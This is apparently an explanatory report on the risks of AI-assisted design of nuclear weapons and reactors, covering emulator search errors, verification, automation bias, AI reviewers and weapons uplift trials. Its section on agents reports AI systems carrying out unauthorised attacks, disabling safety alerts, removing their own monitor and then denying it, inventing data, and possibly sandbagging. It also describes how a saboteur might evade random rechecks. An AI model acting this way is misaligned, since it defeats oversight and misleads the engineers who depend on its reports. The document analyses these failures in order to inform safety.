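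The model may also not know about the danger. One reader imagined that 99% of the people who invented a fusion generator would see that it could become a bomb and keep quiet. The only published instructions would then come from the 1% who hadn't noticed, and a model that learned to imitate published writing would repeat them without a warning. Developers now train their models to do more than imitate text, but much of what experts know about nuclear dangers is secret, so a commercial model might still miss a hazard that someone with a security clearance would spot at once.

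Wentworth concludes that the more complicated the problems an AI can solve, the better it needs to understand what people want, because people become less able to judge the results themselves. He doesn't claim to know how to build such an AI.

### A goal that leaves something out

A search program compares designs by giving each one a score, and the winner may be terrible in any respect that the score leaves out. In an online discussion of AI-designed fusion plants, somebody asked what would happen if the goal were a machine that produces electricity and helium, as a fusion plant does. A battery and a leaking helium balloon would meet that goal. An engineer would see the problem and add another condition, then perhaps limits on radiation and toxic chemicals. But the engineer has to think of each condition, and a goal is often badly chosen because nobody asked about something that mattered.

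Real mistakes are harder to see. Shachar and colleagues warn that MADA, Livermore's AI for designing capsules, might choose a fragile capsule if it maximised only energy.

Suppose capsule A releases 100 units of energy when perfect but only 10 if one layer is slightly too thick, while capsule B releases 80 units when perfect and 75 with the same fault. If half of all finished capsules have the fault, A averages 55 units and B averages 77.5, but a program that scores designs only on how perfect capsules perform will pick A.

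Shachar and colleagues suggest that a better score might multiply the fuel's temperature by a measure of its compression. Designers can also score each capsule many times with small changes, and an emulator makes this quick. MADA's emulator could predict 1,000 variations of a capsule in about two thousandths of a second, while the physics code would need about 83 hours to run them one after another. But an emulator can only predict the effects of changes that its inputs can represent. If its inputs are layer thicknesses, it can't predict the effect of a scratch on the surface.

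Weapons programmes, including the Genesis Mission, have strong reasons to reward speed and low cost. A search that rewarded fast production could favour a component that is easy to make but ages badly, or one that exposes workers to more radiation. Engineers would surely include some safety requirements in the goal, and the team behind the Aires Tide test vehicle checked its final choice against the original requirements. But such a check would miss any problem that the written requirements didn't cover.

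When MADA's users state a goal in ordinary language and let the agent try different scores, the agent partly decides what counts as a good design. A user who sees only the chosen design might not notice which score was used to choose it. It would be safer to have the agent show how several top designs do on every score and let a person choose between them.

### The luckiest of a thousand designs

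Even a perfect goal doesn't help much if the scores are wrong. Every emulator makes errors, and a search tends to pick designs that the emulator has scored too high.

Suppose an emulator scores 1,000 equally good designs with a typical error of 5%, meaning that about two thirds of the scores fall within 5% of the truth. The errors cancel out on average, but the program picks the design with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error in its favour. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, that design will look about 16% better than it is. With only 20 designs, the figure is about 9%.

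Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. The company that bids the most for an oil field is often the one that most overestimated how much oil is there.

In practice, some designs are better than others, so a wide search does find improvements. The table compares the simple case, where all designs are equally good, with one where their true quality varies as much as the emulator's errors do.

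| Designs scored | Equal designs: exaggeration of the winner | Varied designs: winner's real lead over the average | Varied designs: exaggeration of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 11% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 24% | 17% | 17% |

With varied designs, half of the winner's apparent lead is real, so an engineer who trusts the score will expect about twice the improvement that the design delivers. Scoring 1,000 designs instead of 20 gives the engineers a better design, but it also increases the exaggeration by the same amount.

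The exaggeration is most dangerous when a design has to pass a fixed limit. Suppose a part must be 10% stronger than the load it will carry, and all 1,000 candidates are exactly as strong as the load. The winner will almost certainly appear to pass, although it has no safety margin.

A wide search is also more likely to include a design unlike anything in the emulator's training data, which the emulator may score wrongly. Suppose that one design in 200 is like this, and that the emulator exaggerates the performance of such designs by 40%. The chance of including at least one is about 10% in a search of 20 designs and over 99% in a search of 1,000. If one is included, the program will pick it, because ordinary errors of 5% almost never produce a 40% advantage. An agent like MADA's, which studies each round of results before choosing the next designs, could make this worse by choosing more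 designs from the region where the scores are wrong.

The sizes of these effects depend on the assumptions. The 5% figure is invented, and similar designs tend to share errors, so 1,000 variations on one idea may behave like a few dozen independent designs. That reduces the effect of luck, but not the effect of a blind spot that covers the whole group. People also overestimate the winner when they choose the best of several proposals, but they rarely have 1,000 to choose from. The frontier model that worked on Aires Tide produced thousands of options, and Generous and colleagues imagine searches by 100,000 agents.

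A quick remedy is to score the finalists again with a more accurate method. The Livermore researchers could run MADA's 20 best capsules through the physics code in under two hours, at about five minutes each. That would remove the emulator's errors but not the physics code's own, which the emulator shares. A design could therefore win because the code is wrong and then pass the code's check for the same reason. Fusion researchers can discover this by firing the laser at a real capsule, but warhead designers don't have that option.

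### Agents that go beyond their instructions

Even if an AI system does exactly what its users asked, a design can be flawed because a question was left out, the goal was bad, or the design scored well by luck. An agent might also take steps that nobody authorised, hide what it did, or deliberately do poor work (sandbagging). Such behaviour would be especially serious in design work, because engineers who didn't watch each step depend on the agent's account of what it did.

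The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks before its release in September 2026. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests.

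In some runs, Astra kept attacking after being instructed that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. It sometimes recognised in its reasoning that a step was out of scope but took it anyway, because it judged the step harmless or found no explicit rule against it. The attacks harmed no real system. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it cautions that awareness of being in a simulation may have affected the model's behaviour.

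OpenAI reports nearly the opposite. In its own tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at doing only what it was authorised to do. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

Both results may be right. Most programming tasks contain little that would prompt a model to attack anything, so a model can improve on ordinary work and still get worse in unusual situations. A weapons laboratory would need to know both results. OpenAI also acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its tests can show, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in actual use.

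There is much less evidence on sandbagging. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, OpenAI admitted that if a model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was sabotaging safety-related tasks it didn't like. This is one employee's suspicion, not a finding. But if the company's tests would probably miss sandbagging, it is not very reassuring that they haven't found any.

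### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but dropped the plan in late September because of its own test results. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe, which OpenAI treats as problems of "scope authorization".

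The model had also become better at finishing hard tasks without help, and the two changes may be connected. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task gets difficult. A model is not much use on a long task if it asks for permission at every obstacle, but if it never asks, it will sometimes do things its user would have refused. Developers who reward a model mainly for finishing tasks may teach it not to ask.

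A design agent would constantly run into obstacles, such as a simulation that keeps failing because the design can't meet a strict requirement. A good engineer would report the problem, but an overly persistent agent might loosen the requirement slightly to get the simulation to finish, then describe the run as a success.

OpenAI's tests caught the problem before customers could use the model, which is a point in favour of testing. The company will look for the root cause and use further training to reward correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It will also keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so they could have the same problem if that training fails.

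A company may keep using a model internally after shelving it. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, and ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that most of the known incidents with AI agents came from internal evaluations rather than from customers. One was the July 2026 attack on the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, which began as a test. In another that September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. That agent did not run on GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

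### What agents have done in real work

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two more incidents, which happened in October 2026 while OpenAI's agents were doing ordinary programming for the company. In the first, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app. While fixing a testing system, it treated that instruction as permission to switch off safety alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't.

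The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reports in *OpenAI'ın yapay zekâ modelleri, iki vakada güvenlik sistemlerini devre dışı bıraktı* that OpenAI's models disabled security systems in two incidents, and that no automatic mechanism stopped them because OpenAI did not rank either incident among its most serious. The newspaper also mentions six incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 17 September, in which AI systems hid errors, invented missing data and uploaded files without permission. Invented data would be particularly harmful in design work, because a made-up material property could enter a simulation and affect every later result.

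OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the October incidents. It is trying to find out whether its agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring. The chat app incident looks like overzealousness, since the agent read a real instruction too broadly. The false denial in the other incident is more worrying, though an agent can also misreport its actions by mistake. OpenAI could learn more by giving agents similar tasks with monitors that don't interfere with the work. If the agents still removed the monitors, overzealousness would be a much less convincing explanation.

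In each of the October cases, the agent was working on a task that somebody had given it, so these incidents don't show AI systems seeking power for themselves, which Turchin and Denkenberger predict they will do. The remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions might be enough to correct an overzealous agent, but they would do little to stop one that was trying to avoid supervision.

The incidents happened at an AI company, not in a weapons laboratory or a reactor project, and the model that Los Alamos put on its Venado supercomputer is much older than Astra. Venado's classified network would make some kinds of overreach harder, such as uploading files to the internet. But an agent there could still invent data or claim to have run a simulation it had skipped. Engineers can guard against such false claims by checking the supercomputer's record of what ran, as long as the agent can't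 change that record.

Deliberate sabotage would be harder to recognise, because ordinary mistakes are so common. Most of the numerical answers in the Los Alamos fusion test contained critical errors, and a deliberately wrong number would look just like one of these. An engineer can usually correct an honest mistake, look for similar ones and carry on, but one who suspects sabotage has to recheck everything the model has done.

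## Can people check a design that they could not have produced?

People can often check an answer that they could not have found. Finding the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,633 takes patience, but anyone who is told 89 and 97 can confirm it in a minute. Many engineering problems are similar. Ahrens and colleagues hope that machine learning will discover "optimal, non-intuitive" designs for weapon components, which a human engineer would probably not have thought of. If the component is a bracket, engineers can test it by loading it until it breaks, without knowing how the program found the shape.

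Testing a design doesn't work if nobody can run the test, and it works badly if the fault is rare. Suppose one bracket in 100 has a hidden weakness. A single test will miss it 99% of the time, and engineers would need 299 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Ahrens and colleagues note that the weapons complex often needs small numbers of unique parts, and that the failure of any one could cause a catastrophe, so there may never be 299 to test. Other faults take decades to appear. Engineers can heat a part to age it faster, but this relies on a theory of how heat affects ageing, which may be wrong for a new material.

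Checking is also hard when a design lies outside the conditions that anyone has measured. Radha and colleagues, who tested 22 models on fusion questions, describe a problem of this kind. A light fluid holds up a heavier one, and a small ripple on the boundary between them grows. At first it grows faster and faster, following a well-known formula. Once the ripple is large, the formula stops applying and the growth becomes steady. The task is to find the ripple's size at one time before this change and one time after.

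None of the four best models got the ripple's size right at the later time. Claude Sonnet 5 and Inkling Small warned that the formula no longer applied, while GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra used it without a warning. By the physicists' equations, the formula makes the ripple about three times too large at that time. Someone who checked only the earlier time would have found nothing wrong.

The Los Alamos team also tried a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to scientific papers. The model discussed the change in growth better but still did not find the answer. It succeeded when the physicists rewrote the question to say that the growth changes from one kind to the other. The person asking therefore had to know about the change already, and someone checking a new design may not know about a similar problem in it.

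### Checking a simulation

When engineers can't test the real thing, they rely on a simulation and have to check that instead. Verification means checking that the code solves its equations correctly. Engineers can run a problem whose exact answer they know, or divide the object into smaller and smaller cells and see whether the result approaches a fixed value. Validation means comparing the code's predictions with measurements of the real system.

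A code can pass verification but fail validation. For example, a program that predicts how long objects take to fall but ignores air resistance could solve its equations perfectly, so it would pass verification. It would fail validation if tested with a feather but pass if tested with a steel ball, so engineers need measurements from conditions close to those in which they will use the code.

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far wrong a prediction could be. The uncertainty comes partly from chance, such as small differences between manufactured parts, and partly from ignorance, such as not knowing exactly how a material behaves under extreme pressure. Shachar and colleagues, who built Livermore's AI design assistant, say that fusion design has a great deal of both.

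Engineers often run the code thousands of times with slightly different inputs to see how much the results vary. This can't reveal an effect that the code leaves out. A thousand runs of the feather program would all give nearly the same wrong answer. Engineers need measurements to estimate that kind of error. Shachar and colleagues suggest one way to use them: train a model on simulations, then adjust it with experimental data.

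### Margin and uncertainty

The weapons laboratories combine these checks by dividing the margin by the uncertainty. The margin is the distance between the predicted behaviour and the limit at which something fails, and the uncertainty is how far off the prediction could be. If the ratio is well above 1, the design should stay within its limit even if the prediction is rather inaccurate.

The fuel in a hypothetical reactor must stay below 1,200 °C. A simulation predicts a peak of 1,080 °C, which leaves a margin of 120 °C. The table compares a familiar design with two novel ones, one with the same predicted peak and one that should run cooler.

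| Design | Predicted peak (°C) | Margin | Uncertainty | Ratio | Peak if the prediction is too low by the full uncertainty (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1,080 | 120 | 50 | 2.4 | 1,130 |
| Novel | 1,080 | 120 | 110 | 1.1 | 1,190 |
| Novel and cooler | 1,040 | 160 | 110 | 1.5 | 1,150 |

A program told to find the lowest peak temperature would pick the third design. An engineer who looked at the ratio would prefer the first, because many measurements of similar reactors support the prediction for that design.

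The difference between 2.4 and 1.1 means a large difference in risk. If the errors follow a bell curve and the uncertainty covers 95% of them, the familiar design has about one chance in 800,000 of exceeding its limit, while the first novel design has about one in 60. Real errors may not follow a bell curve that far out, so nobody should take the first figure literally.

The ratio is only as reliable as the estimate of uncertainty, which is the hardest part to check. If the novel design's true uncertainty were 121 instead of 110, its ratio would fall below 1. A team under pressure could also improve a poor ratio without changing the design, by persuading itself that the uncertainty was smaller.

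Ahrens and colleagues expect AI to help "reduce design margins" in the specifications for the heat, vibration and other conditions that a weapon must survive, and to do so before experimental data are available. This is a sensible aim, since an overcautious specification can make a part heavier or more expensive than necessary. But if engineers cut the familiar reactor's margin from 120 to 80 and the uncertainty stayed at 50, the ratio would drop from 2.4 to 1.6. A smaller margin is safe only if the uncertainty has also shrunk, which is difficult to show without experiments.

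### Building the reactor to find out

Reactor engineers have a big advantage over warhead designers, because they can build a prototype and measure it. American developers and laboratories have recently done this very quickly. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), an enthusiastic account, reports that seven new microreactor designs went critical in 2026, meaning they sustained a chain reaction. Five were in Department of Energy pilot programmes, and two were experiments at a research centre in Nevada.

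Going critical is a good test of whether designers have calculated the behaviour of neutrons correctly, but it reveals much less about how the fuel and metal will hold up after years of heat and radiation. Freedom Bunker describes the 2026 runs as physics tests, with sustained power still to come. The company Antares has already taken its first reactor apart to make room for another, which it plans to run at full electrical power for six months in 2027. A six-month run is far more informative than a brief test, but a commercial reactor may have to run for decades.

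Civil reactors also face an outside regulator, but the pilot reactors did not need a licence from the NRC because the Department of Energy authorised them itself. Its process includes a preliminary safety analysis, a final one and a review of whether the reactor is ready to start. That is a real check, but the department is also promoting the programme.

A company that wants to sell its reactor commercially will normally still have to convince the NRC. In November 2026 the commission issued guidance for faster reviews of designs that the Energy or War departments have already authorised, as The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports. The same month it narrowed the role of its advisory committee on reactor safety. Using results from a working prototype is reasonable, but reviewers may treat a short test as evidence about conditions it never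 reached, especially if the design is new to them.

### Warheads without nuclear tests

The United States counts 1,054 nuclear tests that it conducted between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Since then it has relied on simulation and smaller experiments, including 34 subcritical ones by May 2024. Each year the laboratory directors and the head of US Strategic Command assess the warheads for the president and Congress. The American Foreign Service Association notes that the directors have certified the programme every year since 1996 without explosive tests.

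That strongly supports the method, but the evidence comes from warheads the United States designed when it could still test them. Old test results can validate a simulation of an old design. The more a new design differs from the tested ones, the larger its uncertainty, as in the invented reactor. A wide AI search would probably stray further from tested designs than a cautious human team would. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts already fear new warhead designs could lead to demands for explosive tests.

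US law no longer prohibits underground nuclear tests. A 1992 law banned them after September 1996 unless another country tested, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so since. The United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Only a voluntary moratorium remains, which successive presidents have kept.

President Trump put the moratorium in doubt in October 2025 by announcing tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then called the tests under discussion "non-critical explosions", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*. Brandon Williams, who runs the NNSA, had told Congress earlier that year that he would not advise testing. In May 2026 Wright said the country did not need explosive tests but acknowledged that the president could order them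 (Salem, 2026, *Wright*). By August a senior State Department official was arguing that suspected secret Chinese tests justified preparing to resume testing (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*).

On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* explains that the agency put the explosives in a large cavity about 300 metres down because a cavity weakens the shock waves that would reveal a secret test. The newspaper adds that Washington still hasn't said clearly whether nuclear explosions will resume.

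Resuming tests would not quickly solve the problem of checking an AI-assisted warhead. The government aims to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a president's decision. Under the 36-month plan, the test would use a weapon from the existing stockpile and only limited measuring equipment, so it would provide little data, and none about a new design. In an emergency, the president could waive the safety and environmental rules that cause most of the delay, but a more useful test would probably take longer to prepare. Even a handful of good tests would miss most faults that affect one warhead in 100.

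Testing would also help rivals check their own designs. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues that if the United States resumed testing, Russia and China would too, and would catch up, since they have run fewer tests and have weaker computing tools. China has run only 45 tests, according to the Hoover Institution. Hoover also quotes a National Academies report which found that very small nuclear tests would have limited value to the United States compared with the tools it already has.

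### When people check a computer's advice

If tests are scarce, more depends on the people who read the simulation results, and people often find it hard to reject a computer's output. Psychologists call this automation bias. It includes following a machine's bad advice and overlooking a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists were told was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

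| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the best group was wrong more often than not when the suggestion was wrong. These were specialists doing a familiar task that they could have done alone. Engineers reviewing a design that they couldn't have produced have less knowledge to fall back on, but unlike the radiologists, they can take days over a decision and run a separate calculation. The study is also small, and reviewing a reactor design differs from reading a breast scan, so the percentages won't carry over to engineering, though the direction of the effect probably will.

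J. Carson Mark's advice to estimate the answer before running the machine would help people check an AI's design. A reviewer who has written down a rough figure for the peak temperature will notice if the AI's figure is very different. Making that estimate is much harder for an unfamiliar design.

Radha and colleagues show how much work a proper review can take. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol three scientific references and asked it to work out when an unusual fusion fuel could sustain its own burning. It returned a dense document, a program and a set of figures, which fusion scientists read in detail. They found that the model had picked out the right information from each reference and, without being told to, had converted the energies in one paper's tables into the form the calculation needed. The scientists could confirm this because they could follow the calculation themselves.

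### AI systems that review AI work

AI could also do the reviewing to save time, and there is some evidence that this helps. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 paper by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, reported that models trained to criticise computer code caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review it. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with a model did this less often than the model alone.

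The Los Alamos fusion study used three AI judges from different companies. Each pair of judges agreed on whether an answer contained a critical error 82% to 88% of the time, and on how many points to give it 60% to 76% of the time. On the ripple problem, Mistral Medium 3.5 gave full marks to an answer with a critical error. GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra both detected the error and gave the answer 40 out of 100. The study used the middle of the three scores, so Mistral's mistake did not affect the answer's final score.

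GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra, acting as judges, both caught an error in an answer to a problem that they had failed to solve themselves. So an AI system, like a person, can sometimes check an answer that it could not have produced. But the two models were comparing answers with a solution that physicists had already written. People reviewing a new warhead or reactor have no such solution, and without one the models might have missed the error.

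Using the middle score protects against one bad judge, but not against two judges who make the same mistake. Suppose each of three AI reviewers misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same fault only 0.8% of the time. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a kind of fault that none of them can recognise, all three will miss the same fault about 10% of the time, which is over 12 times as often. Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal the difference, because each still misses 20% of faults.

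Current models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so using one company's model to design and another's to review may not help much.

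One likely reason is that the models learn from much of the same writing. Radha and colleagues note that the fusion literature favours successful experiments and often leaves out failures. If nobody has published how a certain kind of capsule fails, a model that designs one and a model that reviews it will both lack that information. What a model learned in training is also hard to trace to its source, so a reviewer may not discover that two models got the same wrong number from the same paper.

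A second check is more useful when its errors can differ from those of the first. A physics code that uses another method may not share the first code's errors, though it could still use the same faulty data. A measurement is more independent than a second code. Human experts, like AI models, learn from the published literature, but many also remember failed experiments that the literature may leave out.

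### Faults that somebody meant to leave

All these checks work better against accidents than against sabotage, because accidental errors don't depend on where the reviewers will look. Suppose a design rests on 1,000 calculations and engineers recheck 100 of them at random. If a misunderstanding has spoiled 20 calculations, the engineers have about an 88% chance of finding at least one, and can then look for the rest. If a saboteur has changed only one, the chance of finding it is 10%. If the saboteur can predict which 100 the engineers will recheck and changes one of the others, the chance is zero.

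A capable saboteur, whether a person or an AI system, would also put the fault where testing is weakest. The fault might show up only in a rare kind of accident, or after 20 years. In a warhead, it might be one that only a nuclear explosion would reveal.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, published in 2025, Engels, Baek and colleagues studied contests between AI systems and weaker AI overseers. In one game, the stronger system hid a backdoor in a computer program, which would give an attacker a secret way in, and the overseer had to detect it. The researchers rated general ability on a scale like the one used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 11 games. They estimated that an overseer 400 points weaker than its opponent would succeed about 10% of the time in the backdoor game and about 52% of the time in a game based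 on debate.

These were games between language models, and an engineer can test a real component in ways that the overseers couldn't. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer who is good enough to catch honest mistakes may do badly against a more capable system that is trying to hide something. Engineers can improve their odds by picking parts to recheck at random once the work is finished, so nobody can plan around the choice. They can also plant faults in a design and count how many the reviewers find. Finding 18 out of 20 ordinary mistakes is good evidence that reviewers can catch such mistakes, but a team would have to plant much subtler faults to learn how well the reviewers would detect sabotage.

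## Does AI research help make weapons easier for others to build?

A model that helps a weapons laboratory might also help a terrorist group or a hostile government. Researchers call this help "uplift" and define it as how much more someone can achieve towards a harmful goal with AI than with other available tools, such as a search engine. A model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

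The largest public trial found that beginners gained little from using mid-2025 models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and Anthropic now treats its best ones as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Nuclear weapons are different because a builder also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, so AI would probably help most in countries that can already produce these materials.

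### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

The worry that AI research could make weapons easier to build predates ChatGPT-style assistants. In a 2022 demonstration, researchers made an AI system for finding new medicines look for harmful molecules instead of avoiding them. It produced about 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026).

The list existed only on a computer, and the toxicity of the chemicals on it was predicted. As in any wide search, some of the most extreme scores were probably errors, so some of the 40,000 chemicals may have been harmless. Anyone who wanted to use the list would still have to make the chemicals. The demonstration showed convincingly that a medical tool is dual-use, but not how much it would help someone who wasn't already a chemist. MIT Technology Review reports that many scientists consider current precautions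 sufficient.

### How researchers measure uplift

The cheapest method is to ask the model a set of questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about images, human experts averaged 22%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56%, according to its *System Card* (2026), the safety document Anthropic published when it released the model in June. Small differences on such tests mean little. When Anthropic updated how it ran this test, Mythos 5's score rose to 59% and Claude Opus 5's fell from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order.

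A question set can show what a model knows, but not whether a beginner would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or manage the physical work. Answers that pass may also fail in practice. Anthropic plans to retire an automated test of DNA design because a design that passes may not work in a living cell.

Anthropic asks experts in biology and chemistry to act as a red team, a group that tries to misuse a model so that its developer can learn what it would do. The experts plan an attack with the model's help and then rate that help from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and 4 means that it offered insights few experts in the world could provide. In September, the biologists gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave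 it 0, and nobody gave it 4.

Red teams can explore a long plan, which a question set can't. But their ratings are opinions about a plan that nobody carries out. The experts on these teams also know how to question the model, so a beginner might get much less from it.

A randomised trial measures uplift more directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then compare what they achieve. These trials are slow and expensive, and the participants have to practise on something harmless. The trials also need many participants. In Anthropic's June trial on chemical weapons planning, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet, so one unusually good or bad chemist in the smaller group could have changed the result.

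### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no experience in a biology laboratory. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

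The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks imitated the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. They got a stocked laboratory, safety training and a description of each goal, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. The table compares the result with two predictions.

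| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and experienced forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What happened | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it finished, so the trial can't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

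Other results favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

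Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI became less confident that it was helping, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Why newer models might give more help

The models in this trial are now more than a year old, and one of their main failings was bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a step that participants could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right parts and method before starting practical work.

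The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right parts, but the notebooks showed that many had ordered several parts and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them completed the task. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. If all 56 people had received good advice and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 23 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly despite bad advice may also have been better at practical work. Still, the trial's low success rate is weaker evidence of a permanent barrier than it first appeared.

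Beginners are also getting more practice with AI. Hong and colleagues gave their participants only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Finding out what current models can do would require a similar trial with those models and more participants.

The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, the tasks were separate, and some were simpler than in real life. A participant who passed every task would therefore not have shown that they could set up a laboratory or make a weapon.

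### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds to decide what protection a model needs against chemical and biological misuse. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain a known weapon and use it to cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

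In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1, partly as a precaution, and decided it had not crossed CB-2. It said the CB-2 decision was much less clear than for earlier models. In September, it reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1. Both times, it released a version to the public with extra filters for biology and limited the less restricted version to approved users.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might replace experts came from a defensive exercise. Six pairs, each with a biologist and an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to defend rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a specialist in plant disease. Judges estimated that the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

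That would be a very large saving, but the estimate is a judgement, because no pair worked without the model for comparison. There were also only six pairs, so even if generalists and specialists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by luck. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five pairs in September, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though the judges couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs.

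Anthropic ruled out CB-2 mainly because the models rarely produced new ideas, assessed plans too optimistically and made errors that only an expert would notice. In September, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. These errors give some accidental protection against beginners, but developers have good reason to fix them because users such as reactor engineers need accurate calculations, and the same accuracy would help someone building a weapon.

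The definition of the higher threshold also matters. An earlier version focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The current one depends on whether a model can replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model can help an expert team a great deal without replacing anyone. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up such a team's work on a new biological weapon and materially improve its chances, which makes it less reassuring that the model falls short of the threshold.

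A separate Anthropic threshold covers AI that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy and weapons development. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it, because the model had not doubled the pace of the company's own AI research and was not close to replacing its researchers. These results are little direct evidence about weapons research, where the data, tools and obstacles are different.

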